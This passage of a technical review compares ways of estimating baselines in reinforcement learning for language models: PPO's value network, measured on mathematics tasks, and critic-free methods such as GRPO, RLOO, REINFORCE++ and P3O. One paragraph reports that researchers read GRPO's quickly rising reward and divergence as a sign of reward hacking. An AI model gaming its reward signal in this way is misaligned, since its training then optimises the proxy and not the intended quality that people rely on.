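A language model can resume from any point in a text, so one can measure $V^*$ directly by stopping an answer partway, letting the policy finish it many times, and averaging the rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this for PPO on mathematics problems, with 256 completions from every intermediate step of a solution, which gives estimates with a standard error of at most 0.03. The main analysis used DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, with PPO settings chosen through a wide search.

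The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt offset is therefore the policy's success rate $p$ on the problem, which measures difficulty and has a natural zero. The offset determines the prompt scale, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, whereas with preference scores the two can vary independently.

*TPPO* reports a larger measurement on Qwen3-8B-Base, with the same kind of reward. At five points during training, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems. The researchers sampled 128 completions from each of nine positions in every answer, nearly six million across the two methods they compared. They then checked whether the value network's prediction moved in the same direction as the true success rate from one position to the next.

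| Measurement | Result for PPO's value network | Does an offset error affect it? | Does a tracking error affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in rewards that predictions explain (Kazemnejad and colleagues) | 0.7 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Predictions within 0.05 of the measured value (Kazemnejad and colleagues) | Low at first, up to 65% later | Yes | Yes |
| Picking the best of five possible next steps (Kazemnejad and colleagues) | Near chance (20%) for most of training | No | Yes |
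| Direction of change between two positions (*TPPO*) | 50.3% correct at first, 45.9% at the end | No | Yes |

Both measurements that isolate tracking were near chance, although the explained variance looks excellent. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite the explained variance as evidence that they trained the network well, but a network can explain most of the variance just by learning how hard each problem is. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The rewards then have a variance of 0.25. A network that ignores the answer and predicts 0.9 or 0.1 based on the problem leaves a variance of 0.09, so it explains 64%. With success rates of 95% and 5%, it would explain 81%.

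The value network could easily memorize each question's difficulty, since the policy answered every question 64 times over the run. The network's errors also grew from the beginning of a solution to its end, as they would if it learned little besides difficulty. If it always predicts 0.5 on a problem that the policy solves half the time, it is right at the first token and off by 0.5 at the last, when the solution is either correct or wrong. Kazemnejad and colleagues similarly suggest that memorization works on early steps, which resemble the training data, but less well on later steps, which vary more.

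This is indirect evidence that the network learned the offsets. Examining the network's prediction at the first token, before any answer exists, would test this directly.

Near-ties could explain some of the poor ranking. Most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success, and when five next steps are about equally good, which one looks best depends on sampling noise. However, estimates from only nine completions per step identified the best step with high accuracy, so there were real differences between steps. *TPPO* also repeats its comparison on only the changes that stand out from the noise. In a test of several value networks trained on the same fixed policy, the standard one judged 51.2% of these changes correctly.

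Some of the value network's errors were large. In one answer, the policy generated a false statement that an equation had a single solution. The answer's chance of success fell by 0.99, while the value network's prediction rose by 0.04.

Training results suggest somewhat better tracking than these figures do. Yuan and colleagues pre-trained the value network and then varied the policy's $\lambda$. AIME accuracy was 41.3% at $\lambda=0.95$, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. At 0.95, nearly all the credit in a long answer comes from changes in the network's predictions, so the policy should have done worse than at $\lambda=1$ if those changes were pure noise. Tracking may have been better because their model was four times as large and its value network was pre-trained. Value networks may also catch the few big changes and miss the many small ones, which a count of correct directions would not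 show.

Better predictions improve the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value network with averages over nine sampled completions per step and left PPO's other settings unchanged. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and two thirds of the time, and their 1.1-billion-parameter model did so in nine times fewer updates and a third of the time. The sampled averages correct both kinds of error, so we cannot tell from the gain which kind had hurt training more.

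### A network that adds up changes

*TPPO* proposes a value network with tracking in its structure. When the reward is 0 or 1, $V^*$ is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of one more token:

$$\log\frac{V^*(h_{t+1})}{1-V^*(h_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V^*(h_t)}{1-V^*(h_t)}=\log\frac{P(y_t\mid h_t,\text{correct})}{P(y_t\mid h_t,\text{wrong})}.$$

A token raises the odds of success if it is more common in answers that turn out correct. The network therefore produces one number per position, adds up all the numbers so far, and converts the sum to a probability with the sigmoid function:

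$$V(h_t)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\le t}f(h_i)\Big).$$

The number at the first position is the problem's difficulty in log odds, and the number at each later position is a change in log odds. The design uses separate terms for the offset and the tracking, but both are trained together on the final outcome.

With the policy fixed, this raised the share of correct directions from 50.7% to 52.7%, and from 51.1% to 53.9% on the clearer changes. In full training runs, it raised average accuracy on the mathematics tests by 7.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. An improvement this large seems unlikely to come only from a gain of a few points in tracking.

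The sigmoid may account for part of the improvement. With $\lambda=1$, keeping predictions between 0 and 1 guarantees that a correct answer never gets a negative advantage and a wrong answer never gets a positive one. An ordinary value network can predict 1.1 on an easy problem and so penalize a correct answer. In the paper's ablation, adding a sigmoid and a matching loss to an ordinary value network helped, but less than the full design.

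Preference scores aren't probabilities, so the Bayesian formula doesn't apply to them. A value network could still make one prediction from the prompt and then add a change for each token, in the reward model's units. Developers could then give the first prediction its own learning rate or skip value clipping for it.

### Smaller value networks

A value network as large as the policy takes a lot of memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate 112 GB for one with 7 billion parameters, including the optimizer's data. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a single value network with 0.6 billion parameters can effectively guide larger policies on reasoning tasks, and it combines several small value networks into an ensemble.

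That would make sense if a value network's main contribution were the offset. Judging a half-finished proof may require a model as capable as the one writing it, but a much less capable model can roughly estimate a prompt's average reward. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' linear model predicted about half of the variance in average preference scores from an embedding of the prompt. But the paper's results on policies don't separate the two kinds of error, so this explanation is a guess.

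### From correctness checks to preference scores

Several differences between the mathematics experiments and RLHF affect how far these findings carry over. A correctness reward has a known range, but the level of preference scores is arbitrary, so the value network in RLHF has more to learn about the level of the rewards. It also trains on fewer answers per prompt, eight or nine in the summarization run compared with 64 in the mathematics experiments, so it has fewer chances to memorize each prompt's offset. However, a graded score carries more information per answer than a right-or-wrong reward, and summaries of about 50 tokens leave much less room for tracking errors to build up than solutions of several thousand.

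None of the studies above measured the offset error on preference scores, though doing so would take little compute. A developer could sample 32 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, average each prompt's rewards after the KL penalty, and compare each average with the value network's prediction at the first token. Each average would have a standard error of $0.18\,s(x)$. The offsets change as the policy improves, so the comparison is worth repeating during a run.

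The result would also show when extra answers are worth generating. If offsets vary as much between prompts as scores do within a prompt, a value network that captures half of the offset variance is as good a baseline as the average of two extra answers, and one that captures three quarters is as good as the average of four.

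## Comparisons with methods that use no value network

Critic-free methods drop the value network. Most of them generate several answers to each prompt and estimate the expected reward from their scores, while the simplest subtracts the batch's mean reward from every reward. In published tests these methods usually score a few points higher than PPO, but each test also changed something besides the baseline.

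### What each method subtracts

Suppose the policy writes $k$ answers to a prompt, with scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and mean $\bar r$. GRPO subtracts $\bar r$ from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the $k$ scores. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), named after Ronald Williams's early policy gradient algorithm REINFORCE, subtracts the mean score of the other $k-1$ answers. The two subtractions differ only by a constant factor:

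$$r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

With four answers per prompt, RLOO's leave-one-out baseline gives advantages 4/3 as large as subtracting the mean of all four rewards, which acts like a slightly higher learning rate. GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which puts all prompts on the same scale.

P3O, the pairwise method of Wu and colleagues, samples two answers and follows the gradient

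$$\tfrac12\,\big(r_1-r_2\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}.$$

On the first step of each batch, this is exactly RLOO with $k=2$. On later steps, P3O multiplies this by both answers' probability ratios, and the more stable of its two versions also clips the change in the logarithm shown above. The offset cancels in $r_1-r_2$ before clipping, so clipping can't disrupt the cancellation the way it does in PPO.

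ReMax uses the score of the greedy answer as its baseline. The policy generates this answer by choosing the most likely token at each step. The baseline is valid because it depends only on the prompt and the current policy. It differs from the prompt's average score by the scale times the greedy answer's relative quality. If the greedy answer's score is within one standard deviation of the average, it is a better baseline than the score of one randomly sampled answer. However, the policy has to generate the greedy answer in addition to the sampled ones, and the greedy answer contributes no gradient term of its own.

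The plain version of REINFORCE++ needs only one answer per prompt. Each token's advantage is the answer's score minus the KL penalties still to come, and the method standardizes these advantages over the whole batch. The version with a baseline first subtracts the mean score of each prompt's group of answers, then standardizes over the batch. OPO, from Hao and colleagues, subtracts a length-weighted mean of the prompt's scores and does not rescale the result.

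*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Black, Janner and colleagues, uses a policy gradient method called DDPO to train Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. DDPO standardizes each reward by a running mean and standard deviation kept for its prompt throughout the run, which Black and colleagues liken to a value function baseline. Keeping statistics for each prompt was practical because they used at most 398 prompts, and only 45 for some rewards. In a run of 50,000 images, each prompt gets about 1,100 images if there are 45 prompts and about 126 if there are 398, whereas the summarization run had eight or nine answers per post. Black and colleagues did not test how much the per-prompt statistics contributed.

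The table also includes contrastive rewards, which subtract the average score of the starting model's answers but keep PPO's value network.

| Method | Answers per prompt | What it subtracts | Prompt offset $a(x)$ | Prompt scale $s(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | Value network's prediction | Cancels as far as the network has learned it | Stays |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 or more | Batch mean | Only the average over prompts cancels | Stays |
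| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 2 or more | Group mean | Cancels | Stays |
| RLOO | 2 or more | Mean of the other answers | Cancels | Stays |
| P3O | 2 | The other answer's score | Cancels | Stays |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | Greedy answer's score | Mostly cancels | Stays |
| OPO | 2 or more | Length-weighted group mean | Cancels | Stays |
| Contrastive rewards | 1, plus up to 5 from the starting model | Mean score of the starting model's answers | The starting model's offset cancels | Stays |
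| GRPO | 2 or more | Group mean | Cancels | Cancels |
| DDPO | 1 or more per batch | Running mean for the prompt | Cancels, with a lag | Cancels, with a lag |

Where the baseline comes from a few sampled answers, the offset cancels on average, and sampling noise remains.

### One mean for the batch or one for each prompt

*REINFORCE++* tests whether a per-prompt baseline matters when rewards come from a Bradley–Terry reward model. Jian Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 varied prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. They compared four critic-free methods on Arena-Hard but did not include PPO.

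| Method | Answers per prompt | Score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | 45.1 | 805 |

Plain REINFORCE++ tied for the best score even though its advantages keep all the variation in offsets between prompts. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about two points and the test can't rank the four methods. The results still rule out a large loss in score from ignoring prompt offsets in this setting. That fits the measurements on open reward models, where offsets raise the noise about as much as cutting the batch to between one third and two thirds of its size, an amount that a long enough run can average out.

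Jian Hu and colleagues prefer to divide each method's score by the length of its answers, which puts REINFORCE++ ahead of GRPO. ReMax and REINFORCE++ are then nearly equal, at 0.0560 and 0.0561 per token. A model that won only 25% of the time, with answers half as long, would rank above all four methods.

They also found that GRPO's reward and its divergence from the starting model both rose quickly, which they read as a sign of reward hacking. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation could have contributed, since it gives prompts with nearly tied answers as much weight as the rest. But plain REINFORCE++ also includes the KL penalty in the reward before standardizing, whereas GRPO adds it as a separate loss term, so the same coefficient restrains the two policies differently.

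With correctness rewards, a per-prompt baseline seems to speed up learning. Hao and colleagues compared their baseline with REINFORCE++'s batch statistics on mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and their baseline gave consistently higher training reward. They call the experiment preliminary and report only training curves.

Jian Hu and colleagues recommend the version with a group baseline for tasks where the model calls tools over several turns and many attempts fail. If every answer to a question fails, subtracting the group mean gives each an advantage of zero. The batch mean would instead give them all the same negative advantage, which adds noise to the gradient and contributes nothing to it on average.

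Plain REINFORCE++ is said to work best with rewards of −1 and 1, while the version with a baseline also handles 0 and 1. This is odd because standardizing over the batch turns both pairs into the same numbers. The KL penalty could be why the choice matters, since it is half as strong relative to rewards of −1 and 1. If so, halving the KL coefficient $\beta$ with rewards of 0 and 1 would have the same effect.

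### The argument that small groups give biased advantages

Jian Hu and colleagues object to GRPO on theoretical grounds as well. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the true advantage of answer $i$, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. GRPO estimates it as

$$A_i=\frac{\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon}{D},$$

where $D$ is the standard deviation of the group's $k$ values. They show that

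$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\mid\varepsilon_i\big]=\frac{(k-1)^2}{k^2}\,\sigma^2+\frac{k-1}{k^2}\,\varepsilon_i^2.$$

An unusually good answer therefore increases the standard deviation that its score is divided by. With $k=4$ and $\sigma=1$, the square root of the formula is 0.75 for an average answer and 1.5 for an answer three standard deviations above average, so the better answer gets about half the credit it would get if credit were proportional to quality. When the standard deviation is computed over hundreds of answers, one answer hardly changes it.

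GRPO's bias is mild. On average, every answer still gets an advantage of the correct sign, and better answers get larger advantages. GRPO compresses the extremes, much as reward clipping does, but around each prompt's own mean.

Dividing by a group's standard deviation can't make advantages explode when all the answers have similar scores, despite warnings that it does. No value in a group of $k$ can lie more than $\sqrt{k-1}$ standard deviations from the group's mean, a limit of 1.73 for four answers. The damage seen in the ablations occurs because the division stretches nearly tied scores, including their noise, to the same scale as clearly different ones.

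The remaining objection to GRPO is that it rewards an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt, not for being good in absolute terms. This is true of every method with a per-prompt baseline, including the second version of REINFORCE++, and it doesn't harm the expected gradient. Together, the arguments count against dividing by a small group's standard deviation, but not against subtracting its mean.

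*REINFORCE++* compares the two kinds of normalization on reasoning tasks, using correctness rewards and several answers per question for both methods. The most striking result came from training on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024. GRPO scored 95.0% on those questions and 0.0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% and 2.5%. When a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct, GRPO scored 0.4% on AIME 2025 and REINFORCE++ scored 40.0%. In this experiment, GRPO fit the small training set faster but generalized worse. On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO averaged 55.7, with GRPO behind whenever a puzzle had four or more characters.

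After training on a standard mathematics dataset, the gap nearly closed. REINFORCE++ led by 2.1 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points on another competition, and it trailed by 1 point on problems like those in the training set.

Jian Hu and colleagues also cite a 16,000 GPU-hour study by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025), which found batch-level normalization slightly better than GRPO's. Of the two ablations described earlier, Mistral's showed no significant difference, and the other favored subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. These results give some support for subtracting the mean without rescaling, but little evidence that the choice has a large effect.

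### Results against PPO

Wu and colleagues compared P3O with PPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 6-billion-parameter model, and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with 1- and 6-billion-parameter models. Every 500 gradient steps, they plotted reward against KL divergence from the supervised model, which helps distinguish a better algorithm from one that only moves the policy further from that model.

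On summarization, P3O reached almost the same top reward as the best competing method, with less divergence. On dialogue, it earned a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, with an estimated advantage of 0.1 to 0.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to P3O being preferred 52% to 57% of the time. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time and to the supervised model's 69.3% of the time.

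This comparison best fits Wu and colleagues' argument that PPO suffers from arbitrary offsets, since P3O cancels them exactly. But it doesn't show that offsets caused the gap, because P3O also drops GAE, treats the whole answer as one action and uses two answers per prompt. The PPO baseline came from trlx, an open-source library, and a weak value network or an unsuitable $\lambda$ in that baseline could produce a gap of the same size. Training PPO on the same reward model after subtracting each prompt's average score would have tested the offset explanation directly.

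*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) is the main evidence for RLOO, and reported that much simpler REINFORCE-style methods outperform PPO in RLHF. RLOO's baseline is a group mean, which is the same at every token, so RLOO works like PPO with $\lambda=1$ and can't create a false reward for stopping early. RLOO's lower score in the Arena-Hard comparison also shows how little these rankings carry over between set-ups.

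*REINFORCE++* compares its method directly with PPO, using correctness rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use Python while solving competition problems. Averaged over five test sets, REINFORCE++ with a baseline scored 24.10%, GRPO 22.58% and PPO 21.85%. Much of the lead comes from AIME 2025, where REINFORCE++ with a baseline was more than five points ahead of both, a gap of less than two questions out of 30. Without that test set, the averages are 23.3%, 22.8% and 21.9%, respectively.

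The methods in this test also used different KL terms. GRPO's estimator includes the ratio of the starting model's probability for an answer to the policy's, which can become very large when the policy's probability is close to zero. REINFORCE++ with a baseline uses half the squared log-ratio, which has the same gradient as the intended penalty. This difference could explain part of REINFORCE++'s lead.

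Differences in tuning can easily produce gaps larger than this. Yuan and colleagues improved PPO by more than 12 points just by using a separate $\lambda$ for the value network. Critic-free methods have fewer settings, but tuning affects them too. When Hao and colleagues ran GRPO with a single gradient step per batch, accuracy on three test sets was 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than with two smaller steps, clipping and a small entropy bonus.

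### Why subtracting reference scores changes PPO's results

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, by Wei Shen and colleagues, compares contrastive rewards with ordinary PPO on summaries of 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the contrastive-reward summaries 39% of the time and ordinary PPO's 12%, with ties in the rest. This is puzzling, because the method subtracts a number that depends only on the prompt, which should change nothing once the value network has learned each prompt's offset.

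Besides subtracting, the method rescales, which can make the KL penalty several times weaker, as the section on ablations described. Ordinary PPO may also have been at a disadvantage, because it is unclear from the paper whether the PPO baseline kept the division by a running standard deviation that the team removed from its own method.

The hyperparameters suggest another explanation. The appendix gives $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, citing Ziegler and colleagues. If the experiments used those values, discounting makes positive offsets favor short answers even with a perfect value network, so subtracting a baseline changes the objective. Most RLHF recipes use $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, so the appendix may have the two reversed by mistake. In that case, the subtraction would help only until the value network learned the offset.

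Their own explanation is a theorem. For rewards of 0 or 1, with $c_0$ and $c_1$ as the reward model's error rates on bad and good answers and $r^*$ as the true reward, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r-r_{\text{base}}\big]=(1-c_0-c_1)\,P(r\neq r_{\text{base}})\,\big(2P(r^*=1)-1\big).$$

They conclude that the subtraction gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But the left-hand side of the formula is the average reward on a prompt, which drops out of the policy gradient, so it can't serve as the prompt's weight in the update. The formula also fails when both answers come independently from the same policy, because the left-hand side is then zero and the right-hand side generally isn't. The proof assumes that the two answers are equally likely to agree whether the new one is good or bad, which isn't true of independent answers.

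The remaining possible explanation is that the value network had not learned the offsets and the subtraction removed noise. The batches held only 64 answers, so there was plenty of noise to remove. On summaries, the paper lists margins over PPO of 3, 15 and 28 points with one, three and five baseline answers, which fits this explanation. However, the percentages beside the two smaller margins show PPO winning (45% to 42% and 49% to 34%), so the paper has probably swapped some columns. The gain was also smaller on MT-Bench, a broader test that uses multi-turn conversation. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method scored 6.90 and ordinary PPO scored 6.88.

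*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) also compares each answer with a reference, but the reference affects more than the offset. The reward is a pairwise reward model's estimated probability that the new answer is better than the reference. With an ordinary reward model, this probability would be $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}))$. The same small increase in $r(x,y)$ then raises the reward nearly three times as much when the probability is 50% as when it is 90%. The choice of reference therefore changes the scale of the rewards for a prompt, so it can change the policy even with a perfect value network.

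On a 70-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 52.3 on their internal tests, compared with 50.9 for PPO. The new reward model also predicted human choices more accurately (69.5% against 65.8% on the company's own data), which may explain the gain.

By default, Xu and colleagues' value network reads the reference answer as well as the prompt. In one ablation, it didn't see the reference and learned from the absolute scores of a separate reward model, while the policy's advantages used the win probabilities. As the formulas are written, the value network's predictions were then off by the reference's own score, an error that training could not remove. Results fell by 2.3 to 3.1 points in five of six categories and rose by 0.4 in the other. Xu and colleagues blame errors in the separate reward model's scores, but either those errors or the offset could be enough to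 explain the drops. The experiment is still the closest thing to a test of how much a permanent offset error hurts PPO, and the drops are larger than most of the gaps between methods above.

### Several answers per prompt or a second network

Sampling several answers to each prompt changes the kind of noise but doesn't have to increase the number of answers. A batch of 1,024 answers can hold one answer to each of 1,024 prompts or four to each of 256.

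Assume that the size of the direction vectors is unrelated to the scores, and let $W$ be the variance of the true gradient between prompts. For $N$ answers in groups of $k$ with a group-mean baseline, the variance of the batch gradient is roughly

$$\frac1N\Big(k\,W+\frac{k}{k-1}\,s^2F\Big).$$

With one answer per prompt and a value network that explains a fraction $q$ of the offsets' variance, it is

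$$\frac1N\Big(W+\big[s^2+(1-q)\,\mathrm{Var}(a)\big]F\Big).$$

Ignoring $W$, $k$ answers with a group mean are equivalent to $k-1$ answers with a perfect baseline. If the variance of offsets between prompts equals the variance of scores within a prompt, the noise in units of $s^2F$ is 2 for a single global mean, 1.5 for a value network that explains half of the offset variance, 1.33 for groups of four and 2 for groups of two. By this measure, P3O, which uses pairs, is as noisy as plain REINFORCE++, which uses a global mean.

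The term $kW$ favors small groups, because four answers to one prompt give less information about the whole task than one answer to each of four prompts. Jian Hu and colleagues recommend single answers for general RLHF for this reason. With the numbers above, groups of four do better than a global mean as long as $W$ is below about $0.22\,s^2F$. This condition probably holds for language models, because the direction vectors of different answers are nearly unrelated and the true gradient is small compared with any one of these vectors.

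A value network doesn't reduce the amount of generation needed, and it adds memory use and a forward and backward pass over every answer. It can in principle tell good tokens from bad ones, which a group mean can't. But the value networks in the mathematics experiments tracked progress within an answer at close to chance level, so methods without one may lose little on mathematics. A group mean is also never out of date, whereas a value network with clipped updates can take dozens of batches to adjust to a large shift.

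Logged data can supply several answers per prompt without new sampling. In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) modify Direct Reward Optimization, which trains a policy and a value function together on a fixed set of rated answers. They replace the value function with an estimate from the ratings of each prompt's logged answers and report better results than the original. Their formula sums over only the logged answers, weighting each by its probability under the starting model. As written, it trains the policy to put all its probability on those answers, so the gain may not come from a better baseline.

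Some prompts get only one reward, as when a live user reacts to the one answer they received. Group statistics are then unavailable, and the remaining choices are a batch mean or a value network. A batch mean leaves all the variation in reward offsets between prompts, while a value network removes the part that can be predicted from the prompt text.
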